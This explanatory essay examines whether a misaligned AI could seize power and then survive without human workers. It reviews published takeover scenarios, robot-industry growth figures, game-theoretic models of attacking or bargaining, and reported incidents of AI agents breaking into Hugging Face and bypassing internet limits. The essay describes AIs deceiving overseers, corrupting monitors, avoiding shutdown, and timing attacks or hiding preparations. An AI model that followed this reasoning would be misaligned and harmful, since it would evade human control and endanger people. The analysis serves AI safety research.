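Yudkowsky expects a much more intelligent system to need less evidence than people do. He notes that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict protein shapes, and that fewer have asked since AlphaFold 2, an AI program from Google DeepMind, began predicting them well. But he agrees that an AI could not learn to build nanotechnology by failing a million times, and would have to apply what it had learned from other problems. The critics doubt that this would work without physical trials.

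The first systems smarter than people might also lack the computing power to design such machines. One commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* thought they might first need far more hardware, which could take many years to build. In that case, the AI would need the human chip industry to supply the hardware it used to design a replacement for that industry.

A quick route to independence would give an AI a reason to delay its attack. At a 20 percent yearly risk of shutdown, it would have an 80 percent chance of surviving a one-year research project but only an 11 percent chance of surviving ten years of waiting for robots. With the other numbers from the earlier example, it should wait for the research to finish, but it would attack at once if robots were the only route to independence.

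Defenders of these scenarios reply that molecular machines are only one example and that an AI needs only one route to work. If three independent routes had a 5, 10 and 20 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one working would be about 32 percent. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* was glad that Yudkowsky had stopped treating exotic nanotechnology as a main threat in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

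However, the routes would become available at different times. Hacking household and factory robots is a common alternative to nanotechnology, but it requires a society that already has enough robots to do people's work. If the 5 percent route is new technology and the other two depend on robots, the chance that an AI could kill everyone and survive before robots could replace people would be only 5 percent, compared with 32 percent over the longer run.

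## Scenarios in which robots are built before the attack

An AI would not need molecular machines if people built it enough ordinary robots first. In a robots-first scenario, the AI attacks only after it has a robot industry and no longer depends on human workers, so the self-defeat argument no longer applies. Robots appear in all five takeover stories below, but only two put a complete robot industry before the killing.

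The most detailed scenario is AI 2027, a forecast in story form that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with several colleagues in April 2025. Turchin sketched a shorter plan in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote the short story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, which he calls his worst nightmare and not a prediction. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, argues that AIs no smarter than people could still defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

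| Story | Who builds the robots, and why people agree | Robot numbers and growth | What people still do when the attack comes | What could break the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Hired workers in the US and China, because each country fears the other | A million new robots a month by the end of 2028, doubling in about a year or less | Almost nothing the AI needs | A capable AI that stays loyal to people, or slower factories |
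| Turchin | One country's industry, under an AI that rules through human puppets | An industry about as large as the world economy, after about a year | Ordinary work everywhere outside that country | A strike on the country while it is still building |
| Sable | Companies short of workers during a pandemic that the AI started | No total; factories add robots as workers die | Most physical work at the outbreak, and less each year | Loss of key specialists, or discovery of the cause |
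| Clymer | The AI's recruits and captured survivors, mostly after the attack | About 8,000 at the attack; more robots than human laborers by 2031 | Nearly everything | Lack of power and skills at the AI's bases |
| Karnofsky | Companies, because AI makes money, and the AIs' human allies | Hundreds of millions of AI copies; no figure for robots | Not specified | An early shutdown of the main data centers |

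### Why people would build the machines

AI 2027 has two endings, and the robots and the attack come in the one where the United States and China keep racing. By the end of 2027, an American company has a superintelligent system, Agent-5, that secretly works for an earlier misaligned model. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup then, but people might still "pull the plug", so it waits. In their notes to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that it cares more about reliability than speed. By waiting a few years, it would lose only a tiny part of the space it hopes to colonize, but if it acted too early, people with nuclear weapons might stop it for good.

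Agent-5 then persuades the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and China's AI makes the same case about the US in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones, where an AI plans production and the government waives the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI come to work there for very high pay. The AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, much like Cotra's workers with earpieces. The zones make some weapons and consumer goods, but mostly they build more manufacturing capacity.

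*My Takeaways From AI 2027* names regulation and the time it takes to build factories as bottlenecks that might slow automation. In an arms race, a government that fears losing a war has a strong reason to waive regulations, though it has less control over construction times.

Two rival countries could both build robot zones even if neither government is foolish. Suppose that losing control to an AI would do a country 100 units of harm and that losing the arms race would do it 10. If one country builds robot zones, the chance of a takeover is 10 percent, and if both do, it is 15 percent. A country whose rival is building can expect 20 units of harm if it holds back, 10 from losing the race and 10 from the risk of takeover. It can expect 15 if it builds, so it builds, although both countries would be better off if neither did. A treaty could solve this if each side could check that the other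 was complying. In AI 2027, China offers a treaty in late 2027, and the American company's leaders advise the president against it because they think they are winning.

Commercial competition keeps the construction going after the arms race ends. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which the AIs have secretly designed to serve themselves. New zones still open around the world because early investors have become trillionaires and others want to join them.

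Karnofsky relies mainly on profit. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely, and estimates how many copies its developer could run on the hardware that trained it. In his example, training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and each copy needs 10^14 a second, so the same amount of computing provides

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work,

or about 300 million years. The developer could run several hundred million copies for a year. The copies would earn money, which would pay for more hardware and more copies. Karnofsky expects companies to spread AI through the whole economy in this way, perhaps until it controls large numbers of cars, robots and weapons.

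But all these copies could still only work remotely, and running them would make the AI more dependent on the people who maintain the grid. Running 300 million copies at once would take about 30 million GPUs, if each performed roughly 10^15 operations a second, as an H100 does. Those GPUs would draw around 30 gigawatts, the output of about 30 large nuclear reactors.

### Whether AI 2027 has enough robots

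By the end of 2028, the zones in AI 2027 are making a million robots a month. AI 2027 estimates that the robot economy would double in about a year if it had to support itself, and faster while it could trade with people. If output doubled every year, the factories would make about 32 million more robots before the attack in mid-2030. If it doubled every six months, they would make about 60 million. By the earlier estimate, around 11 million robots working day and night could replace the workers in a civilization of 100 million people. There would therefore be enough robots, provided they could do every kind of necessary work.

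The starting figure is harder to accept. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière consider plausible three years after a surge in demand. AI 2027 reaches that rate in about one year. However, many of its robots may be simpler than humanoids, and superintelligent systems design them. The scenario models this build-up on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a million superintelligences could manage such a conversion about five times as fast. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, took about three years from groundbreaking to reach its peak of roughly a plane an hour. At five times the speed, that would take about seven months, which fits the scenario. But Ford could buy metal and machine tools from existing suppliers, while a robot industry would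 quickly need more precision gears than anyone now makes.

The notes also compare the robot economy to Tesla's car factory in Shanghai. The factory makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons, so it produces its own weight in less than a year. But this comparison leaves out the plants that supply its steel, tires and chips. If the factory weighs 600,000 tons, it makes its own weight in about five months. If its suppliers, with their mines and power plants, weigh nine times as much, the whole system would need about four years. The car factory is therefore poor evidence for a doubling time of one year. One year is still a defensible estimate, because Binder's calculation includes the suppliers and gives a doubling time of one to two years.

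By the time of the attack, most human jobs in AI 2027 are a charade. A few niche industries still trade with the robots, such as collecting old equipment for scrap. The robot economy probably still meets the standard of self-sufficiency that Cotra and Lee discussed, since robots could presumably collect scrap themselves. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, writes that a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. But the scenario's chapters on the robot economy don't explain how robots learn to run a chip plant, which is probably the hardest part.

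Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, questioned whether the attack would work. He objected that only one side in the story has the powers of advanced AI, and argued that a biological attack would be far from certain to succeed if the defenders had them too. In AI 2027, the defenders' superintelligent AI is itself the attacker, because the American and Chinese systems made a secret deal. The plan therefore depends on no capable AI taking the humans' side.

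### Building robots in one country

Turchin wanted a scenario that would make sense to people who doubt both superintelligence and nanotechnology. In it, an AI takes power in one country, builds a robot industry there and then attacks the rest of the world. Because it already controls the government, it doesn't need an arms race to persuade people. The robots build more robots, including humanoids that can operate machines made for people. Turchin considers chip plants the main difficulty and guesses that the build-up might take around a year.

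He also thinks the robot industry must grow to about the size of the world economy. If it started at a thousandth of that size, it would need ten doublings, so it would have to double every five weeks to finish in a year. At four months per doubling, Binder's fastest estimate, the growth would take more than three years. Turchin expects the AI to build underground for secrecy and protection, so it couldn't use solar power on the surface and would have to excavate space for its factories.

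An AI that only had to keep itself running could manage with a much smaller industry. Turchin may set the size so high because he also wants the AI to have enough robots and hidden data centers to survive any retaliation. The country is most vulnerable while it is still building, and the time this takes lets other AIs take over other countries. He suggests that the AI could slow its rivals by hacking, and that gaining power in other countries might be more productive than fighting them. If the AI gained power in every country, the result would be close to the AI 2027 scenario, and it would have the world's factories and no need to dig.

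Karnofsky's AIs also need a protected place to build, because people who discovered a plot early could shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers. The AIs set up an "AI headquarters" with servers, factories and robots on property that human allies buy or rent for them. They expand it with money they earn, and the headquarters might become dangerous enough that governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with some small countries. The AIs could also help people manufacture robots with hidden back doors and take control of them later.

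None of this requires the AIs to be self-sufficient. Karnofsky asks whether AIs could defeat humanity, and he counts enslaving or containing people as defeat. A headquarters that buys its chips and electricity from outside could win a war but be unable to keep running if the losers all died. His argument supports the claim that AIs could take control, but gives little evidence on whether they could then do without people.

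### Attacks that begin while people still run industry

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept the core of the self-defeat argument. In their scenario, Sable, a model trained by a company called Galvanic, decides against releasing a disease that would kill everyone, because it could not survive once the power failed and nobody maintained the data centers. It instead releases a slower disease that causes a mild cold or no symptoms at first, and cancer later.

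The pandemic makes people depend on Sable while Sable still depends on them. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, every GPU in the world is used to run a smaller version of Sable that designs a treatment for each patient. Six months after the outbreak, 10 percent of the world's population has died, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. A year later, the cancers are returning and factories have begun making humanoid robots to replace the dead. Meanwhile, the surviving workers keep the power on. The pandemic also comes in several waves, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each new wave gives people another reason to automate.

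Industry would survive the loss of a tenth of its workers far better than the loss of nearly all of them. Suppose 1,000 essential skills are each known to only two people. If 10 percent of people die at random, about ten of those skills will be lost, compared with about 940 if 97 percent die, as in Clymer's story. Sable could also protect the specialists it needed, since it designs their treatments.

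Replacing the dead with robots would take longer than the story suggests. A tenth of the world's workers is about 360 million people. If a robot working around the clock did the work of four or five of them, Sable would need about 80 million robots, or nearly seven years of production at a million a month. It could manage with fewer, because software can do office work and a smaller population needs fewer services. Still, it would have to keep much of the workforce alive for years while scientists looked for the source of the disease.

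Sable eventually no longer needs people, either because it has enough robots or because it has invented something better. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think a real AI would have to go through all these stages. They explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They could plausibly have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and then skipped straight to superintelligence. In that version, Sable would end its dependence on people by inventing new technology, and the same doubts as before would apply to how quickly an AI could do that.

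Clymer's AI, U3, attacks much earlier. In August 2026 of his story, people still outnumber robots by a million to one, which implies about 8,000 robots, fewer than manufacturers had actually built by then. U3 doesn't wait for companies and armies to hand it control, because rival AIs are becoming stronger every day. Under the rule for attacking or waiting, U3 has a low chance of surviving the wait with its goals intact, while Agent-5's chance is high because it has corrupted the systems that monitor it and made a deal with its main rival.

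Before the attack, U3 sets up hidden bases on every major continent and stocks them with computers, batteries, construction machines and weapons. It also provokes a war between the United States and China so that they use up their missiles. After it releases a pandemic, recruits from criminal groups and cults staff the bases under constant surveillance and make radios, vaccines and protective suits. Russia surrenders in exchange for vaccines and crops. By January 2027, 3 percent of humanity is alive, and U3's soldiers round up survivors. U3 is building nuclear plants by 2029 and has more robots than human laborers by 2031. It then keeps the remaining people alive under glass domes, so humanity does not go extinct in the story.

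A reader commented that 3 percent of humanity could not maintain the necessary industry and that the AI, U3, would soon stop working. Those 240 million people would be enough, but few of them would have the right skills. U3 chooses its allies because they are easy to manipulate, but it could have given vaccines to chip engineers and grid operators instead.

Electricity would be a problem much sooner. U3's secret clusters contain the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, which would draw around ten megawatts. Running them for a day would drain about 4,000 electric-car batteries. Clymer's list of equipment includes batteries but no generators or solar panels, though a competent AI would presumably bring some. The chips could last longer, because at the failure rates considered earlier, 62 to 86 percent would still work after five years.

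The growth in robots is also very fast for a ruined economy. If half the survivors work, U3 must go from 8,000 robots to more than 120 million between January 2027 and about the middle of 2031. That is 14 doublings, or one every four months, which matches Binder's fastest estimate for a complete and undamaged robot economy. If the robots had to outnumber only ten million human laborers, they would still have to double about every five months. The scenario's dates are also inconsistent. The pandemic begins in June 2026, but it is also described as starting two weeks into a war that begins in July. Clymer warns that his guesses are probably far off.

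### The objection that building a full industry is slow

An AI that built robots before attacking would at first depend more on human industry. To become independent, it would have to take control of mining, chipmaking, metal casting and assembly, and every new factory would initially require more miners, technicians and power plants. If it attacked halfway through, it would be worse off than when it started because it would depend on even more human labor.

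Kokotajlo and Lifland accept part of this. In their account, the young robot economy relies on shipments from the human economy and on human mines, and takes apart existing equipment for materials. They expect millions of superintelligences to find new deposits, some on the seabed, and invent better ways to process ore before the robots outgrow the old mines. New mines commonly take more than ten years from discovery to production, and TSMC's first Arizona plant took more than three years from the start of construction to making chips. If both happened five times as fast, as factory conversions do in AI 2027, the chip plant would take about eight months and the mine at least two years. A deposit found in mid-2028 would then start producing around the time of the attack.

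A common argument is that the AI wouldn't have to organize the automation of production, because companies are already automating their own parts of the production chain in the expectation of profit. Samsung, for example, is planning unstaffed chip plants. The AI could wait for the companies to finish and then take over what they had built.

This is convincing for most of the chain, but less so for the last few percent of tasks, which Lee expects companies to leave to people. No company earns more by making the entire chain run without people. AI 2027 avoids this problem because the AI plans the zones' production and can automate a task at a loss. Military rivalry would also help somewhat, since a government that expects a war wants to make everything at home rather than rely on foreign suppliers, but it could still use human workers to do so.

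These gaps are harder to fill in the other stories. Karnofsky's companies have no reason to fill them, so the AIs would have to do it themselves at their headquarters. Turchin's AI can order its country to fill them but has only about a year. In Sable's case, the pandemic makes different things profitable, because a company can no longer count on its human helpers to stay alive.

The objection is mainly about how long the build-up would take, not whether robots could be built before the attack. A longer build-up would make an early attack like U3's more tempting and give rival AIs more time to appear.

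### How AI 2027's timetable has held up

AI 2027 gives exact dates, which can be checked. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said he and his coauthors wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. He acknowledged that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but thought specific hypotheses were useful even when unlikely.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65 percent figure is an average across categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, but the project trusts that number less because nearly half of those predictions are about computing power.

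The results varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast $18 billion, but its valuation rose more slowly than predicted. The best score on a test of software repairs was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85 percent. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, but AI had sped up AI research less than expected. If the 65 percent pace continued, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place during 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the AI Futures Project moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

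The grading did not cover robots, because the scenario's production figure is for the end of 2028 and could not yet be checked. Progress in software and revenue is also weak evidence about the production of gears and motors. If robot production nevertheless advanced at 65 percent of the scenario's pace from its publication in April 2025, it would reach a million robots a month around the start of 2031, and the same adjustment would move the attack to the spring of 2033. Robot production would then be close to the top of the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible by that time.

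## Whether dependence gives people time and bargaining power

An AI that needs human workers has a reason to keep people alive, but that doesn't let people make demands of it. Farmers have a reason to protect the bees that pollinate their crops, but bees can't bargain with farmers because they don't know how useful they are and can't agree to stop working. Dependence may therefore delay extinction without letting people use the delay to protect themselves.

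### How much time dependence buys

The critic who argued with Byrnes about solar panels cared most about the delay. The critic thought the hard part of a takeover was not killing people but automating enough of the economy to no longer need them. An AI could do that, but not within days. In the meantime, people would mainly have to watch the servers of the few companies able to run such a system. The critic thought this would greatly help AI control, which means limiting the damage a hostile model could do, for example by checking its work and restricting what it can reach.

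Jurkovic, who started the 2024 LessWrong debate, suggested deliberately making the delay longer. People could limit how many robots exist or what they can do, or they could pause AI development before an AI became able to build molecular machines. He gave no figures for these limits.

Slowing the growth in the number of robots would give people more time than a one-time cut. Suppose an AI needs 10 million capable robots, 100,000 exist today, and the number doubles every year. The AI would have enough in 6.6 years. Scrapping half of today's robots would add one year, whereas a rule that stretched the doubling time to two years would add 6.6. A cap of one million robots would keep the AI below 10 million for as long as every robot-making country enforced it, but it wouldn't stop an AI that needed fewer robots or replaced them with something from a biology laboratory. A long delay could also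 tempt an impatient AI to attack early.

Limiting what robots can do might cost the economy less. For example, governments could let robots carry, weld and inspect, but allow only people to repair chipmaking machines. The AI would then lack practice at an essential skill no matter how many robots there were. Chipmakers would probably fight such a rule, since Samsung's new robotics team is likely to work on maintenance first.

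However, people could lose control long before an AI could do without them. Jurkovic expected the point of no return to come much earlier than the killing. He guessed that an AI would take over once hundreds of thousands of robots as capable as people were working in factories, or once it had built molecular machines. A self-sufficient industry would probably need millions of robots. Cotra also thinks a takeover could come before self-sufficiency, and warned in Planned Obsolescence against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI before taking precautions.

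Byrnes compared such an AI to Joseph Stalin, who became a dictator with ordinary human intelligence. The critic agreed that an AI could take over in a similar way, and expected any successful takeover to do so. But the critic pointed out that Stalin was willing to wait, already held a powerful office, and made alliances that he later broke. He also didn't have to build a civilization from nothing. An AI could likewise take over an economy that people kept running. If it did so in 2030 and became self-sufficient in 2040, its dependence on people would keep them alive for those ten years, but they would live under its rule.

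### What people would need in order to bargain

People could win concessions by threatening to stop work only if several things were true:

- They know that the AI is hostile.
- They can act together.
- They can withdraw labor or electricity at a cost they can bear.
- The AI can't replace them a few at a time.

An AI that needed people would have strong reason to hide its hostility. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that a company would want to get rid of a misaligned AI because a system that shares 40 percent of its owner's goals is worth much less than one that shares 80 percent. But a company could make that comparison only if it knew the AI's goals. If a hostile AI hid them and did excellent work, the company might keep it.

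Even an open attack can take time to trace. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An AI that behaved well until it had enough robots would leave investigators much less evidence.

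People might also fail to act together. A commenter on Turchin's scenario noted that many people dislike how companies are run but can't change it, and thought resistance would be no easier once AIs ran them. Turchin expected nuclear-armed countries to resist if they saw an AI taking over elsewhere. The commenter replied that a country that gave up AI would fall behind those that kept using it. An AI could exploit this rivalry by offering one country better terms than another. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, the race toward superintelligence also creates a significant risk of war between rival states.

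There is better evidence that developers can stop their own systems. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

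These pauses show that a company will accept a delay when its own systems misbehave. But in each case one company made the decision, about computers it controlled, and no customers rely on a model still in training. Competition limits even this kind of pause. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its safety policy so that it would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

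Withdrawing industry from AIs that ran ports, farms and the power grid would be much harder. Workers at thousands of firms would have to stop at about the same time, and everyone would lose what the AIs provided. Salib and Goldstein cite a RAND study by Vermeer, who argued that countering a rogue AI might require shutting down the internet worldwide. One commenter on Turchin's scenario expected that once robots worked in every important factory, using a kill switch would hurt people almost as much as it hurt the AI.

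A short contest might favor people. If people cut off the electricity, an AI confined to ordinary data centers would probably run out of diesel for its backup generators before most people ran out of food. But an AI with its own solar panels, spare chips and repair robots could hold out much longer than a city.

The AI could also avoid a contest by keeping each demand small. Suppose people would lose 30 units by cutting off the AIs, and an AI demands something worth 10. People would probably give in. After ten such demands they would have lost 100 units, though no single demand was large enough to justify cutting off the AIs. Anyone who foresaw the pattern would want to refuse the first demand, but they would have to convince everyone else that more were coming.

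Replacing workers a few at a time would have a similar effect. Suppose humanity's ability to stop the AIs is worth $1 trillion, and that each of 1,000 firms would destroy a thousandth of it by automating its part of the production chain. A firm that saved $10 million by automating would cost humanity $1 billion. If one person in 100,000 is an owner of the firm, the owners' share of that loss is only $10,000, so they would automate. Customers would encourage them by buying the cheapest goods. One commenter on Turchin's scenario wrote that people could put every AI company out of business by buying only goods made without AI, but didn't expect them to do it.

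### Whether people would notice the preparations

Governments could slow this replacement if they recognized it as dangerous. In his AI Impacts post, Heninger expected people to notice an AI's industrial preparations more easily than its deception. He also worried that people might ask an AI to prove that it could recreate itself, for example by designing a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from materials it finds. He called this obviously dangerous. A company that asks an AI to run a chip plant without staff is making a similar but less dramatic request.

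Others replied that the preparations would look like ordinary business. One commenter on Turchin's scenario saw no need for secrecy. If an AI could design a data center that robots maintained, companies would happily buy and sell it and help with whatever the robots couldn't do yet. The robot economy would gradually outgrow the human one and outbid people for land, security and political influence. The commenter compared this to the enclosures in early modern England, when landowners fenced off land that villagers had shared. Another commenter imagined a secretive, AI-run hedge fund that bought companies and handed more and more of their decisions to AI. The companies' share prices would rise, and the commenter found it hard to imagine a lawmaker stepping in.

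These views are compatible, because people can see a robot factory without knowing what it is for. Suppose there are 10,000 highly automated sites and a hostile AI secretly controls five of them. Inspectors have a test that flags 90 percent of the hostile sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. They would flag about 504 sites, fewer than 1 percent of them hostile. Shutting down all 504 would be expensive, and their owners would have good reasons to object.

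Automation that loses money might be a better warning sign. An AI planning to outlive people would have to automate even tasks that people do more cheaply. It might also store old chips that no customer wanted, or build sites where robots could repair one another without outside parts. A government preparing for war might do some of these things too, and a small solar-powered warehouse would be hard to notice.

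Cotra thinks it is worth watching for such steps even with present-day models. She wrote that if Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, then still hypothetical, tried to take over the world in the summer of 2026, it would be trying to become more self-sufficient, and people could look for signs of that. The delay would give them more time to look. If inspectors had a 10 percent chance each year of discovering an AI's preparations, they would have about a 65 percent chance over ten years. But they would need to make the discovery while they still had the power to act on it.

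### Why neither side can promise restraint

People who discovered the preparations in time might prefer a deal to a fight. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some agreement that both prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) gave two main reasons why rational states sometimes fail to reach one.

One is that each side hides what it knows about its own strength. In 1904 Russia refused to compromise with Japan because it believed Japan wouldn't dare to attack. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. The Japanese couldn't explain how they planned to win without spoiling the plan, and the Russians wouldn't have believed a mere claim of strength. People who were sure that an AI couldn't survive without them might also refuse to compromise. If the AI had a hidden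 site that could keep it running, it couldn't prove this without showing people what to destroy.

Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem. Nobody can hold a rising side to its promises once it has grown strong, so the weakening side may attack while it can. This can happen even if each side understands the other's motives perfectly and both want to avoid the losses of war.

In Fearon's model, two sides divide the same prize in every period. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize from then on. If people are the weakening side and an AI is the rising one, people should attack now when

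δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

where p1 is the AI's chance of winning a war now, p2 is its chance later, c is what war would cost people, and δ is how much they value next period's prize compared with this period's.

For example, let the prize be worth 1 in each period and let δ be 0.9, so that having the prize forever is worth 10. Suppose the AI would have a 10 percent chance of winning a war now and a 90 percent chance later, and that people would lose 0.5 by fighting, whoever won. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.5, or 8.5, to people. If they wait, they can get at most the whole prize this period and 0.05 in each later one, because the AI will by then offer them just enough to keep them from fighting. That is worth only 1.45 in total.

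People in this example attack because, in Fearon's words, the declining side "fears the peace it will have to accept", not because they expect the AI to kill them. That peace could leave people permanently disempowered. Their best time to act would be early, when they had the least evidence that the AI was hostile. If they waited until the AI had a 60 percent chance of winning and their losses from war were 3.5, fighting would be worth only 0.5 to them, and they would accept almost any terms.

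People would have trouble making credible promises too. A developer might promise never to delete a model, but the developer's later managers or a government could delete it anyway. An AI that revealed its real goals in order to bargain would also make itself easier to switch off.

Concessions can make the problem worse if they add to the other side's power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and war followed. In later work, Fearon found that this kind of war is possible only if even the smallest concession makes a sudden, large difference to who would win. Many concessions to an AI, such as another thousand delivery robots, would change little. But if it lacked only the machines to make photoresist, giving it those could end its dependence on people.

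Fearon also noted that a rising side can sometimes avoid being attacked by limiting its own strength. An AI that wanted peace could support a cap on robots, or leave one essential job to people. This would reassure them only if they could check that it hadn't secretly built a replacement.

### Trade between people and AIs

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, apply this theory to people and AIs. They think current law makes conflict likely, because an AI is its owner's property and the owner may delete it at will. Their model gives the two sides these payoffs:

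| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever one side does, the other gets more by attacking, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each. Any other payoffs ranked in the same order would give the same result.

The payoffs assume that an attacker can use what it captures, but an AI that needed human workers might not be able to. If it had only a 30 percent chance of keeping its machines running, a surprise attack would be worth 1,500 to it, less than the 3,000 it gets from peace. But people would still gain by attacking, and an AI that expected them to attack would do better to fight. Peace becomes stable only if people also depend on AIs, so that attacking is worth less than 3,000 to them. Then neither side has a reason to attack unless it expects the other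 to. Dependence on AI weakens people's threats, but it could also make peace easier to keep.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a law against deleting AIs would be enough. Such a law gives AIs something only by taking it from people, so AIs would expect people to repeal it. The law also works only if there is enough to share. In their model, an AI needs a payoff of more than 1,000 to prefer obeying people to fighting them, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, so the total must be more than 4,000.

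They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might then develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach, but courts could enforce billions of small trades. If each trade gives both sides a payoff of 3, each side will have gained more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades, which is better than attacking.

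This calculation ignores discounting, the lower value that people or AIs may put on later gains. A footnote says that including it would generally just mean more trades before cooperation won, but that is too optimistic. If each trade is worth 99 percent as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − 0.99), or 300. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, each trade must be worth more than 99.94 percent as much as the one before. An AI that traded once a day could discount the future by almost 20 percent a year and still prefer trade, but one that traded once a year could discount it by only about 0.06 percent a year. An AI that expected people to delete it soon would put less value on later trades, so its choice would depend heavily on whether it trusted the law to last.

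Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. But neither group could build machines to replace the other.

Trade with AIs might last longer than many people expect. Even if AIs became better at every job, their time might be so valuable that they would still pay people to do some of the work. Economists call this comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal would do little good once people lost that advantage. They also note that cooperation is stable in their model only if trade has no fixed end date. If both sides knew the date, an AI would gain more by attacking than by trading once fewer than 1,667 trades were left, and people would have a reason to attack before then.

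AIs could bring that date closer by spending their earnings on robots and power plants. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs keep their rights only if they did not use their wealth to become more dangerous. They also think people would be less safe if AIs had rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their abilities. With those limits, trade could make the period of dependence longer and more peaceful, but people would still face the commitment problem when it ended.

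### Counting the people AIs still need

Nobody knows how fast that end is approaching, because nobody has measured how many people AIs still need. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra proposed tracking how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. She would start by asking how automated TSMC's chip plants and the steps of power production are now, and which tasks people and robots each do. A full map of this production would show how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain millions of AIs.

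Some of the evidence already exists. Companies know how many people they employ at each site, and a strike can force them to say how many they can't spare, as one did at Samsung. An owner could also run a plant without staff for a week and record every time someone had to step in. Many firms would want to keep such figures secret, so governments might have to require firms to disclose them.

Whether the AIs could keep running would depend on which people died. Suppose they rely on 100 essential jobs, with 20 qualified people for each, and one person can do each job. Up to 1,900 of the 2,000 people could die without stopping the AIs, as long as one survived in every job. But the AIs would stop if the 20 people who knew any one job died. A useful survey would therefore report both the smallest workforce that could keep the AIs running, here 100, and the smallest group whose absence would stop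 them, here 20. An AI planning to coerce workers would need to know the first number. The second is the fewest people who could stop the AIs by refusing to work.

The number of people the AIs needed would also depend on how long they had to last. They would need grid operators within a day but might not need quartz miners for years. It would also depend on which AIs had to keep running, since a single copy in a solar-powered warehouse needs far fewer people than the millions of copies that serve customers.

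Repeating the survey every year would show a trend, but the trend might not continue. If the smallest workforce fell from 30 million to 3 million in five years, at the same pace it would reach 3,000 in another 15. The decline would slow long before that if Lee is right about the last 1 percent of tasks, but if Cotra is right about general-purpose robots, a single new model might take over many of the remaining jobs at once. Publishing the full map would also be risky, because a hostile AI could use it to decide which workers to keep alive and which to replace first.
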